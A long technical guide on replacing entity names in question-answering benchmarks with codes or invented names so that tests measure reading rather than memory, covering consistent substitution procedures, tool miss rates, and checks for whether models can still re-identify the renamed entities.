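Comparing only the first and last columns would overstate BERT's use of memory by a factor of about three. The further loss from random strings also varies a lot between models. On TriviaQA, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, two relatives of BERT, each lost 10.8 points when the new names came from the same test set. With random strings, RoBERTa lost another 32.2 points but SpanBERT only another 16.4. SpanBERT's training involved filling in whole missing phrases, which probably helped it handle names it had never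 seen.

The division isn't exact, because a name from the same test set can still clash with its new surroundings. The loss on TriviaQA also overstates the problem. Its builders matched questions with web text automatically, so the text may not contain enough evidence for the answer, and BERT may have learned to rely on names instead. Losses were much smaller on the three datasets where people marked the answers.

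On HotpotQA, replacing place names with real names from a database lowered BERT's score by 11.9 points, compared with 2.3 for people's names and 3.0 for organisations' names. Yan and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen fewer different place names during its training on these tasks. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names into SQuAD and found that people's names were the hardest. They also found that larger models were more robust, while Yan and colleagues saw little difference by size. The two studies used different names and replaced different parts of the text, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for a new benchmark.

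The origin of a real name could also matter. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6 when the new people's names came from the United States and 44.8 when they came from China. The gap for SpanBERT was only 3.9 points, and newer models may have largely closed it. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by about 1%, and real names showed no consistent advantage over synthetic ones. But that study tested recall of facts that the surrounding text pointed to, not whether a model can follow an unfamiliar name from one document to another.

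*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models can see through insincere politeness, found larger effects when it renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice items. It kept ranks, relationships and dialogue, and repeated the test with a second set of names. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, while a model trained for the task kept its overall accuracy with both sets. The four may have remembered the original scenes or picked up hints from the original names, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing a second set of names is still a useful precaution because it shows whether a result depends on the particular names chosen.

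### Missing and misleading clues

A name usually shows what kind of thing it refers to. Yan and colleagues trained a program to recognise names in SQuAD passages, and it recognised 84.4% of the original place names among the answers. Replacing these with real names from a database lowered the figure to 43.2%, and replacing them with random strings lowered it to 27.6%. A reader with the same difficulty might not realise that "Uqlcs" could answer a question about a city.

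The surrounding text often shows what type of thing a name refers to. In "the director of K", K must be something that has a director, but "Which is older, K or R?" doesn't show what K or R is. *Ask Safely* (2025), a study of privacy in database queries, reports that GPT-5 mistook the film "Solo" for an actor when a question asked for the directors of films that starred the actors of "Solo". GPT-5 made such mistakes more often when the system hid sensitive words, which left it with fewer clues. Accuracy under the privacy method also fell as the number of hops grew.

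Typed codes avoid this confusion but may give away more than a real name does. "Lincoln" could be a person, a city or a film, but "City-3" can only be a city, which makes it even easier to pick the only city in the context without finding the director. A builder can reduce this problem by using broad types, such as "Place" for cities, regions and countries, and by including several entities of the type the question asks for.

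Deußer and colleagues compared codes with other replacements by giving GPT-4o mini the same items in several forms. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, it scored 0.70 with typed codes, 0.58 when all entities of a type shared one label, such as "CITY", and 0.52 when every entity became "REDACTED" or a blank. Most of this loss came from the model no longer being able to tell entities apart. The further drop of 0.06 may come from losing the type, but with 375 items it could be due to chance.

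They also tried random strings, replacing "London" with "Xj92Lp" throughout. Across three benchmarks, GPT-4o mini did about as well with these as with typed codes, or slightly worse. Such strings had greatly reduced BERT's performance on TriviaQA, so newer models may be better at tracking arbitrary labels. Adding a sentence saying that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

A long item needs many codes, and "Person-14" is easy to mistake for "Person-41". It is unclear whether models often make such mistakes. In the main comparison by Deußer and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's score didn't change on MuSR, whose items contain about nine different entities on average. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, a test of answering from retrieved documents, whose items contain about 35. But across all eleven benchmarks, they found no significant correlation between the number of entities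 and the drop in score. RGB also differs from MuSR in other ways, and the software that replaced the names missed almost a tenth of them, which could have broken links between documents. None of these experiments changed the similarity of the codes while keeping everything else the same.

Codes can also carry meanings that the builder didn't intend. *Semantic Deception* (2025) tested four language models, two of them reasoning models, on simple sums in which new symbols stood for digits and operators. The reasoning models did significantly worse when the symbols were ordinary words or had other misleading associations. Redefining a plus sign is a bigger change than renaming a film, but the result is still a reason to avoid codes that already mean something. In running text, "I" looks like a pronoun, and "X" may suggest an unknown quantity or a social network. An invented film title such as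 "The Last City" could cause similar trouble.

Replacing ordinary words has a much larger effect than replacing names. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the meaningful words in logic problems with symbols but kept the logical structure. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), performance dropped almost to the level of random guessing. The experiment replaced even the words that express how things are related, so it doesn't prove that models can't reason over meaningless labels. A builder should keep such words, like "director" in "the director of K", and the column headings. The experiment also used 2023 models, and the newer ones that Detkov and colleagues tested had no trouble combining two supplied facts about invented entities.

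### Background knowledge that a reader would normally use

A name also brings to mind background knowledge that a reader may need to understand a text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs suggest deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of careful management at a profitable technology company. Once both announcements say that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees, a reader can't tell them apart.

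To test whether this matters in practice, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to read transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors and estimate the risk that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. All the transcripts in the main test dated from after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised what happened next. It still predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from the anonymised ones. When the researchers used both estimates together, the one from the anonymised transcripts added nothing significant.

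They then kept one category of detail at a time and hid everything else. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, restored much more of the original estimate than keeping place names did. So the loss didn't come from names alone, and masking figures as well as names would probably increase it.

In a further analysis, the model had to quote the passage behind each of ten risk judgements. About 41% of the lost predictive power came from passages that had disappeared or that the model no longer chose. The other 59% came from cases where it quoted the same passage as before anonymisation but judged the risk differently. Anonymising a document can therefore change how a model interprets the words that remain.

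How a builder should count this loss depends on the test's purpose. GPT-4o-mini couldn't recall the future downgrade, but it could recall that a company was a struggling retailer. A pure test of combining supplied facts should exclude that parametric knowledge, but someone who uses a model to read financial reports would want the model to apply it.

Some questions become impossible to answer without such knowledge. Deußer and colleagues give the example of a school science question about what happens in a solar eclipse. A model that had answered it correctly chose the wrong option after their software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with two location codes, because it could no longer tell which body was which. Another question asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and the software replaced "Europe" with a code. Neither question came with documents that explained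 the codes, so wrong answers to them don't measure reading ability.

In a third question, the euro had moved from $1.36 to $1.40. With codes in place of the two amounts, the model concluded that the euro had lost value, though the codes didn't show which amount was larger. Numbers in a comparison must either stay or have replacements that keep the same order, which is one of the rules in the benchmark by Tighidet and colleagues.

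On average, Qwen2.5-72B's scores fell by 6.9 points across the eleven benchmarks, while those of the much weaker Teuken-7B fell by 2.3. Deußer and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on information about specific entities. That is plausible, but Teuken-7B's scores had less room to fall, since they were 0.00 on one benchmark and 0.01 on another even with the original names.

### Which replacement suits which test

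Typed codes are the best default for a pure test of combining facts. They remove almost everything a name suggests except the type, so a correct answer has to come from the relations in the supplied context or from a guess. The builder should assign the code numbers at random and run the test with at least two different assignments. Bare letters are enough for short items whose wording makes every type clear. Kim and colleagues could use them in OMHBench because each table lists only ten entities, all of one kind. Every question must also be answerable from the context alone, which is worth checking with a human reader because codes make the text harder for people too.

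Invented names suit a realistic reading test better. Text about Tarvin Oskell resembles ordinary input, in which many people and companies are new to the model, and an odd format is less likely to make the model fail. Invented names take more work to create. Tighidet and colleagues required theirs to be pronounceable, to fit the entity's type and to match related words, such as a place's name and the term for its inhabitants. They also searched Wikipedia and the web to check that nothing real had the same name. Even good invented names remove background knowledge, so a test that uses them measures how well a model reads about unfamiliar subjects and may understate how well it reads about familiar ones.

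In a retrieval test, the form of a name affects how easily the model or a search program can find the documents. A word-matching program may split "Film-2" into "film" and "2", which occur in thousands of documents, and a single letter is hardly searchable. A unique word such as "Ombrelight" can make the search too easy, because it appears only in the documents that matter. Invented names that share parts, as real ones do, are a reasonable compromise. Gu and colleagues renamed Toronto as Metrovale and its university as the University of Metrovale, so a search for the city would also find the university. These points follow from how word-matching search works, and are worth testing on the search program being used.

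Ordinary real names are useful replacements for people's names in any of these tests, because they look familiar and are easy to find in public records. A model is likely to remember facts about a famous place or work, so a builder should use its name as a replacement only to test whether the model follows the documents when they contradict what it knows.

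## Replacing names consistently in a benchmark

A builder has to replace every mention of a name in an item and use the same code each time. In the worked example, one leftover "Inception" is enough for a model to recall Nolan and London. If Nolan is Person-4 in the table but Person-7 in his passage, nobody can connect the film to his birthplace and answer the question. The following procedure guards against both errors.

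```
1. List every entity in the item, with all the names the item uses for it.
2. Decide which entities to replace.
3. Draw one new name per entity. Redraw it if it is taken or already occurs in the item.
4. Make a table of old and new strings, sorted from longest to shortest.
5. Go through the question, reference answers, distractors, passages and tables once each,
   replacing the longest match at each point.
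6. Make the charts and recordings again from the changed data and text.
7. Search everything for leftover names and double substitutions.
8. Check that the context still leads to exactly one answer. Repair the item or drop it.
```

Suppose the passage on Nolan also mentions that he studied at University College London, and later calls him just "Nolan". The replacement table for these names would be:

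| Old string | New string |
|---|---|
| University College London | University-1 |
| Christopher Nolan | Person-4 |
| Inception | Film-2 |
| London | City-3 |
| Nolan | Person-4 |

The order of replacement matters because some names contain others. A program that replaced "Nolan" before "Christopher Nolan" would produce "Christopher Person-4", which leaves his first name in the text.

### Listing the names and deciding which to replace

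Aliases are easy to miss. An article may write "Bong Joon Ho" without the hyphen, "Cuaron" without the accent, or only a surname. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, had a language model list the entities in a conversation, give each a code such as "Person1", and rewrite the conversation using the codes. They report that a language model can recognise "RDJ" as Robert Downey Jr., a kind of match that rule-based systems often miss. They didn't measure how many names their model missed, so anyone who uses this method should still search the result for the old names.

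Wikidata's lists of aliases can help with that search. *IRC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify an entity from someone's recollections when the text doesn't name it. After a language model had rewritten the recollections, a program searched them for each entity's listed names and found names remaining in only 25 of 25,161. But only 51% of the entities in the benchmark's database had any alias, so for the others the program could search only for the main name.

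The next decision is which categories of names to replace. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced eleven types, including people, nationalities, organisations, places, products, events and works of art. They kept dates, amounts of money, percentages and other numbers because a text can lose its meaning without them. The same choice suits most multi-hop items. In the worked example, this means replacing the films, directors, cities and nationalities but keeping "filmmaker", the column headings and the years.

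A name should stay if the question depends on general knowledge about it that the context doesn't supply, as with "Earth" and "Sun" in the earlier eclipse question. If keeping such a name would also let a model recall the answer, the item is unsuitable for name replacement.

Some titles, such as *Get Out*, are also ordinary words or phrases. A program that ignores capitalization would turn "get out of the car" into "Film-1 of the car", while one that requires an exact match would miss "INCEPTION" in a heading. For titles like these, the builder should replace exact matches automatically and review matches that differ only in capitalization by hand.

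### Drawing and substituting the new names

Each entity needs its own new name. If a program picks names for 20 people independently from a list of 200, the chance that at least two people share a name is about 63%. Removing each name from the list after use prevents this.

Language models can also reuse the same name when asked to invent new ones. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) used a small model to replace personal details in documents such as invoices and payslips. In a pilot run, their prompt always contained the same three examples, and the model copied "Alice Johnson" from one of them as the new name for a Chinese, a Japanese and a German person. Varying the examples stopped the model from giving everyone the same name, though it still drew on a small pool of names.

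Sadani and Kumar stored one replacement for each entity, and their final system scored a perfect 1.000 for consistency. That score only measures whether repeated mentions of an entity get the same new name. A system that renamed every person Alice Johnson would also score 1.000, so a benchmark builder should separately check that no two entities share a new name.

The simplest way to replace names consistently is to use a fixed table. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared a model's internal activity on questions with and without the real names. For questions about Harry Potter, they wrote 83 replacement rules and applied them from the longest name to the shortest, so that "Hermione Granger" was replaced before "Hermione". Harry Potter became Alex Ryden, and Hogwarts became Crystal Academy. The rules changed 85 of the 96 question-answer pairs, and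 the other 11 contained no names from the table. Unchanged pairs are worth reading, because they may contain names missing from the table.

For another part of the study, Peleg and colleagues listed five replacements for every name. The first version of a question used the first replacement for each name, the second version used the second, and so on. This is an easy way to produce several consistent sets of names.

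Even when names are sorted by length, a name can be replaced twice. Suppose a builder uses real names as replacements, changing Christopher Nolan to Jordan Peele and Jordan Peele to Daniel Hughes. If the program applies one rule after another, Nolan becomes Peele and then Hughes, so both directors end up with the same name. The program can avoid this by going through the text once and never revisiting a replaced passage. If it works from a list of character positions, it should start at the end of the text, as Sadani and Kumar did. Otherwise, replacing "Inception" with "Film-2", which is three characters shorter, would shift all the later positions.

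### Derived names, pronouns, dates and units

A new name can remove a connection that the old one made obvious. A reader can infer from "Mexico City" that the city is in Mexico, but "City-1" doesn't show that it belongs to Country-1. If the question needs that fact, the builder has to state it in the context. Invented names can preserve such a connection, as when Gu and colleagues named a university after its renamed city.

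Adjectives formed from names need their own entries in the table, so that "Mexican filmmaker" can become "filmmaker from Country-1". Lowercase words derived from names are easy to overlook. Gu and colleagues renamed only entities whose Wikidata labels began with a capital letter, so Albert Einstein was renamed but the element einsteinium was not. A sentence saying that einsteinium was named after the renamed scientist would have identified him, so they removed the pages where this could happen.

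Pronouns can usually stay if the invented names match them. Yan and colleagues did this by replacing men's first names with other men's names and women's with other women's. However, if the question says "she" and only one of the four passages is about a woman, a model can use the pronoun to pick that passage without using the table.

If the dates would identify the entities, the builder can shift them all by the same amount, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. SynthWorlds and SocietyBench do this. A shift that isn't a whole number of weeks changes the weekdays, so a date like "Monday 3 May" may end up with the wrong weekday. Amounts and units should normally stay as they are. A builder who rescales sales figures must rescale every figure in the same unit, including totals and differences, but leave percentages alone. Replacing each amount with a code would hide which is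 larger, as happened in the question about the euro.

### Tables, charts and recordings

The builder has to use one replacement table for the whole item. If Nolan becomes Person-4, he must be Person-4 in the distractors too. The builder also has to replace every accepted form of the answer. For example, "London" and "London, England" in the reference list both become "City-3". If an old form stayed on the list, a model could get credit for the remembered answer.

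Names also appear in captions, file names, chart legends and the hidden descriptions attached to images. Redrawing a chart from the renamed data is safer than painting over its labels. Similarly, the builder should make a new recording from the renamed transcript. Photographs and logos are harder to anonymise, because a model may recognise a face or a badge without any name. The builder can replace these with neutral images or drop the item from the benchmark.

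The order of the rows can also carry information. In the worked example, the four films are listed alphabetically by title, and the passages alphabetically by first name. Renaming preserves both orders, so the builder should shuffle the rows and passages, and use the same new order in the named version.

If a benchmark item appears in several languages, every version should use the same replacements. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on forecasting social events, uses the same placeholders in its Chinese and English editions so that neither can reveal the names hidden in the other.

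### How many names automatic tools miss

Cohen and colleagues wanted to train language models that rely on documents instead of memory, so they removed names from the training text. A recognition program found the names and replaced each with a code made of its type and an identifier, such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same code throughout a document. After checking 50 documents by hand, they estimated that the program had missed 10% to 13% of the mentions. They did not try to link different names for the same person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally got different codes.

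Despite these gaps, the models learned very few facts about named entities. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text answered 40.3% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, and 39.7% of those in SQuAD without documents. An otherwise identical model trained on the anonymised text scored 3.8% and 1.9%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the missed names were mostly rare ones, which account for little of the knowledge in such tests. Many facts also link two names, and a model can learn the link from a sentence only if the program misses both names. If the program missed each name independently with probability 0.13, it would miss both only 1.7% of the time.

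Their standard procedure also replaces the names in the test questions. This alone could have produced low scores, because even a well-informed model can't answer where PERSON184 was born. But for a smaller model, they report the same closed-book average, 2.9%, with or without replaced names in the questions, which suggests that the model had learned little.

A benchmark builder can't expect the same success from a tool that misses 10% to 13% of names, because the models being tested have already been trained on ordinary text. When Cohen and colleagues continued training one such model on anonymised text, its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. Such a model can still recall who directed Inception if the tool misses that one title.

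The worked example mentions films, directors and cities 17 times, including once in the question. If a program missed each mention independently with probability 0.13, it would find all of them only about 9% of the time:

```
0.87^17 ≈ 0.09
```

A recognition program is therefore useful for making the first list of names, but an exact search should do the replacing. If the program recognises "Inception" in one place, the search will find it everywhere else.

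Other studies have measured different kinds of failure, so the rates below aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Mentions of names that the program missed | 10–13% |
| Deußer and colleagues | Names and other identifying details that the program missed | under 9% |
| Yan and colleagues | Items in which some mention of a person's old name survived | 4 of 30 |
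| Sadani and Kumar | Personal details still present after replacement | 24.9% |
| *IRC-Bench* | Rewritten texts that still contained a listed name | 0.1% |

Sadani and Kumar found the same 24.9% whether they replaced the original details with labels, randomly generated details or details from a language model. All three methods used the same program to find the originals, so none could replace any that it missed. Yan and colleagues did better with organisations and places, where an old name survived in only 1 of 30 items for each.

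### Editing text or generating it from renamed facts

All of these studies edited existing text. The alternative is to rename the entities in a database and then generate documents from it, as Gu and colleagues did with Wikidata for SynthWorlds. A language model wrote a document about each entity using only the renamed facts, then marked each mention with the entity's Wikidata identifier. Gu and colleagues used these identifiers to produce a matching version with real names.

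They wrote the invented version first because a model writing about Austria might add details about Vienna from its training. It has no training on an invented country, so it is more likely to keep to the supplied facts.

Generating the documents avoids having to find every old name, but a model can omit or distort facts. Gu and colleagues therefore rejected documents that mentioned entities outside the supplied facts, and compared the versions to make sure that little besides the names had changed. Before writing questions, they had another model check which facts each document expressed. Two researchers then checked 798 facts on 28 pages and found that the documents expressed 98.8% of them and contradicted none.

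The questions can still contain errors. One published example from the version with real names asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which appears to be an invented name that the conversion missed. A researcher had checked 30 pairs of questions and found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as about 10%.

Generated text can also read unnaturally. For example, the document on the writer Robert Silverberg includes the sentence "His given name is Robert". Building the collection of more than 6,000 documents and its multi-hop questions cost $372 in model fees, about half of which went to checking whether a model could guess the original entities.

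Editing is better for an existing benchmark, or when the test needs the style and layout of real documents. Generation is better for a new benchmark that needs many items in matching versions, if plainer text is acceptable. Generation also requires a database of the necessary facts, which may not exist for company reports or court cases.

### Telling damage from lost memory

Replacing names can lower scores by stopping models from answering from memory or by damaging the questions. Deußer and colleagues measured the combined effect on five models, using 6,210 items from eleven benchmarks. They replaced names with codes that show the type of entity, including in the prompts' worked examples. The table gives the average of each model's eleven benchmark scores and shows how much the drop depends on RGB, which tests answering from retrieved documents.

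| Model | Original text | With codes | Drop in points | Drop without RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.70 | 0.63 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.28 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

RGB accounts for at least half of every model's total loss. Its items contain an average of about 79 mentions of names and other details, so a miss rate just under 9% would leave about seven mentions unreplaced in each item. But MuSR's items contain about 67, and GPT-4o mini lost nothing there, so missed names alone don't explain the loss on RGB. The averages don't show how much of that loss came from models no longer being able to answer from memory and how much came from questions damaged by the replacement.

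Damaging a question can also raise a model's score. In one medical question, the software replaced three of the four answer options with product codes, leaving only "Microtubule monomeric protein" readable. It also changed "his wife" to "Azalea Kahler", which hid her relationship to the patient. A model that had answered the original question wrongly got full marks on the damaged version.

Deußer and colleagues call this an accidental improvement. They say that removing the other options made the right answer easier to choose. But their published record doesn't support that explanation, because the model chose option A, the readable one, while the listed reference answer is C. The full marks may therefore come from a scoring or reporting error.

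Scoring rules can give the same answer different scores. On a question about a Mars rover, a model chose option D both times, but it scored zero when it wrote out the whole option and full marks when it wrote only "D".

### Checking each item before release

Someone who hasn't seen the original should answer each question from the anonymised context. A strong model can do the first round, with a person reviewing its failures. The reviewer should drop or repair an item only if its context no longer supports the answer. If the model answers an item correctly with real names but fails with new ones, it may have used memory the first time, in which case the item is exactly the kind that belongs in the benchmark.

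The builder should also trace the answer through the evidence. In the worked example, each code has to connect two places:

```
question:   Film-2
table row:  Film-2 → Person-4
passage:    Person-4 → City-3
answer:     City-3
```

A program can check that every link is present, and a person can check that the sentences still support it. These checks would catch a passage that refers to Nolan as Person-7. They would also flag the eclipse question, because no document connects its codes to anything.

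Another check is to reverse the replacement table, apply it to the changed text, and compare the result with the original. If the table turned both "Christopher Nolan" and "Nolan" into Person-4, the restored text will have his full name where the original had only his surname. Any other difference needs an explanation. The reversed table needs to be sorted from longest to shortest, because "Person-1" is part of "Person-14". A separate search for the old names is still necessary, since a name the program never replaced will look correct in the restored text.

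For SocietyBench, Wang and colleagues searched for doubled replacements and malformed dates, and later compared the anonymised text with the original paragraph by paragraph, event by event and as a whole story. They repaired damage while keeping the new names and dates. After such repairs, a builder should search again for old names, because rewriting a sentence can bring one back. If an item can't be repaired, the builder should remove it from both the named and anonymised versions so that the two scores still cover the same questions.

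## Checking whether a model can still guess who is meant

Suppose the worked example also had a short passage about each film, and after name replacement one passage read "Film-2 is a 2010 science-fiction film about a thief who steals secrets from people's dreams." People who have seen Inception would recognise it, and so would a language model that has read about it. Working out the real entity from the remaining details is called re-identification.

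Re-identification lets a model use memorized facts that the new names were meant to block, but it doesn't always give the model the answer. A model that recalls Nolan and London must still work out that the expected answer is "City-3". It could do this by matching Nolan to the passage on Person-4, a filmmaker born in 1970, and reading the city there. It would then have skipped the table and completed only one hop by reading.

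### Clues that survive renaming

A single unusual fact can be enough for a model to guess who or what is meant. Describing Film-3 as the first film not in English to win the Academy Award for best picture identifies it as Parasite. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. The sentence contains no name but can only mean Barack Obama. An exact figure can also identify its subject if many texts repeat it.

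Ordinary facts can also identify an entity in combination. Suppose a model knows 5,000 films, of which 1 in 50 came out in 2010, 1 in 40 has a director born in 1970 and 1 in 10 is science fiction. If these properties are independent, the number of films expected to match all three by chance is

```
5,000 × 1/50 × 1/40 × 1/10 = 0.25
```

A film that matches is therefore probably the only one that does. The same reasoning applies to people. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a study of privacy in chatbot use, cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) uses this idea to measure risk by estimating how many stretches of text contain a unique combination of names.

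Recognising one entity in an item can also help a model identify the others. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recovered a hidden name more often when it was the only one hidden in a passage than when all the names were hidden. A model that recognises Parasite in the worked example may therefore find the other three films easier to guess. The builder has to test the whole item, because a model may be able to guess an entity from the others even if that entity seems hard to guess alone.

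### How to run the check

```
1. Ask the anonymised questions without the context.
2. In a new conversation, give the model the full context and the question,
   explain that the names are replacements, and ask for the real ones.
3. In the ordinary test run, search the model's reasoning and answers for
   real names that the context does not contain.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on items it identified and items it did not.
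```

The closed-book rerun can't detect most re-identification because it removes the clues. The model gets only "In which city was the director of Film-2 born?", without the plot, the years or the passages. Even a model that would recognise Inception from the full item has to guess from the question alone, so a score near zero doesn't show that the new names prevent recognition. The rerun can still find old names left in the questions, questions whose wording identifies the entity, and answers that are easy to guess.

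The tester should ask the model for several guesses at the real names and the clue behind each, since the clues show the builder what to change. The grading should separate exact identification from a near miss. For SocietyBench, Wang and colleagues gave the anonymised text to a panel of three language models and distinguished answers that named the specific event from those that named only the kind of event and those that were wrong.

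A correct name can be a lucky guess. For example, "Christopher Nolan" is a sensible answer for any British filmmaker born in 1970. *ANIMASK* (2026), a benchmark on role play in stories, ran five memory tests on every story with each of six models. One test showed the first 300 words and asked for the title, and another hid a character's name. The researchers reviewed the suspicious results by hand and found that some involved names that are easy to guess. A benchmark builder can estimate the effect of guessing by asking the same question about similar items with wholly invented entities and counting how often the model gives the same famous names.

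A model may also recognise a person but decline to name them. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, asked GPT-4 to name people in anonymised court rulings, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. The tester should count such replies separately from wrong guesses. If a question involves a film and its director, asking for the film's title instead of the director's name may help avoid such replies.

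The names to search for in the model's reasoning come from the replacement table. The search should also flag related names that were never in the item, such as Leonardo DiCaprio, who starred in Inception. Gu and colleagues counted such outside entities in SynthWorlds.

A model can also reveal that it remembers a company by describing it. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a stock-trading benchmark that gives models only prices and figures calculated from them, so any remark about a company's brand or industry has to come from memory. When one model could see the real stock codes, it called a stock a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more. When the codes were replaced but the numbers stayed the same, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. But a model can use a memory without mentioning it, so finding nothing in its reasoning is weaker evidence that it didn't recognize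 the company than finding a name is that it did.

The last step is to check whether the model scores higher on the items it identified. Suppose it identifies 40 of 200 items and answers 34 of them correctly, along with 112 of the other 160. It scores 85% on the identified items and 70% on the rest. Memory could explain the gap, but the identified items might just be easier to read. Testing a second model that can't identify those 40 items helps to separate these explanations. If it also scores 15 points higher on them than on the rest, they are probably easier. The builder should publish the 70% score beside the overall score of 73%.

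Even the 70% may include some help from memory. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), a study of economic forecasting, points out that any evidence of memorisation gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. For example, a model that fails to name *Inception* when asked may still associate dream thieves with London.

### AnonyRAG and the task of restoring names

AnonyRAG, a dataset that Dong, An and colleagues introduced in *Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025), shows that a closed-book rerun can be misleading. They made it from the novels *Water Margin* and *Dream of the Red Chamber* in Chinese and *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch* in English. A language model listed the people and places, and a program replaced their names with codes such as "PERSON#200". The model also wrote questions and answers, using questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as patterns, and the program replaced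 the names in them with the same codes.

Of the 1,397 items, 294 are multiple-choice questions. The other 1,103 belong to a task called Anonymity Reversion, in which the model sees a question and its answer with codes in place of names and has to recover the original names. In one item, PERSON#588 mistakes a punchbowl for a finger-glass in a story that PERSON#200 tells about a wedding feast. The model has to identify PERSON#200 as Queequeg, the harpooner in *Moby-Dick*.

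The table gives accuracy in percent over both kinds of item. Youtu-GraphRAG is the researchers' own retrieval system. Simple retrieval picks the passages most similar to the question.

| Setup | DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3, English | Qwen3-32B, Chinese | Qwen3-32B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Simple retrieval | 12.5 | 43.0 | 7.6 | 26.8 |
| Youtu-GraphRAG | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 40.1 |

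Without documents, the models may have restored hardly any names. About 181 of the 709 English items are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing on those items would score about 6.4% overall even if the models restored no names. A builder who ran only the test without documents would conclude that the codes worked.

With retrieved passages, the models restored many more. DeepSeek-V3's 43.3% on the English items corresponds to about 307 correct answers. Even if these included every multiple-choice question, at least 126 must have been restorations:

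```
English:   (307 − 181) / 528 ≈ 24% of restoration items
Chinese:   (295 − 113) / 575 ≈ 32% of restoration items
```

These are minimum rates under the dataset's own scoring. An item can hide up to seven names, and the language model judge may have accepted answers that restored only some of them.

The restoration task rewards memory, although Dong and colleagues present the dataset as a way to stop models from relying on it. Unless the program missed a mention, "Queequeg" appears nowhere in the anonymised text, so a model that had never read about *Moby-Dick* could not produce the name, however well it combined the evidence. Dong and colleagues also told models in the prompt to use their own knowledge when the retrieved text wasn't enough. A high score therefore shows that the retrieval system found good clues and that the model could still identify the characters despite the codes.

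Famous novels are hard to anonymise because training data is likely to contain both their full text and much writing about them. The AnonyRAG rates don't apply to other material, but they show that consistent codes alone are a weak defence for well-known subjects.

### Measured rates on other material

Nyffenegger and colleagues masked the person's name in paraphrased Wikipedia biographies. They gave each model the first 1,000 characters and counted the model as correct if any part of the name appeared in its five guesses. They also tested 7,673 Swiss court rulings, and a separate set of seven rulings for which they had collected news reports. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) masked the only character name in short passages from 20 novels and asked for the title and author. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to name the companies in their anonymised conference call transcripts.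 *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used models with web search to trace interviews with unnamed scientists to specific scientific works.

| Study | Material | Model | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | Wikipedia biographies | GPT-4 | 71% |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | Court rulings | Two small legal models | 1 person in 7,673 rulings |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | Court rulings with news reports | GPT-4 | 5 of 7 |
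| Srivastava and colleagues | Passages from novels | Average of several models | 34% |
| Wu and colleagues | Conference calls, names and numbers replaced | GPT-4o-mini | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | Conference calls, also paraphrased where needed | GPT-4o-mini | 9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Stock prices | Best of ten models | 3% |
| Li | Interviews with scientists | Models with web search | 6 of 24 |

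The rates depend heavily on what information the models already had. Few people in the court rulings are famous, but GPT-4 could identify most of the defendants in the small set when it was given the news reports. In the *OWL* experiment, accuracy was 64% with the character's name visible and about half that with the name masked. For books published in 2024, it was close to zero.

Stock prices were hard to recognise because few texts repeat them day by day. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the best model included the right stock among five guesses 10.2% of the time. Five random guesses from about 300 stocks would include it 1.7% of the time, so the prices helped the model identify the stock, but only a little.

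Multi-hop benchmarks made from Wikipedia most resemble the biographies, and current models may do better on them than GPT-4 did. Nyffenegger and colleagues found that larger models identified more people, and that most models improved as the text grew to about 2,000 characters. MuSiQue items are longer, with 20 paragraphs each. In the same study, paraphrasing lowered the average score of five models only from 0.35 to 0.33 for texts of the same length. If a benchmark lets models search the web, the naming test should allow it too.

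### Removing clues without removing evidence

Deleting the details that give the entity away may also remove information the question depends on. For the birthplace question in the worked example, deciding what to delete is fairly easy.

| Detail | Needed for the question? | What to do |
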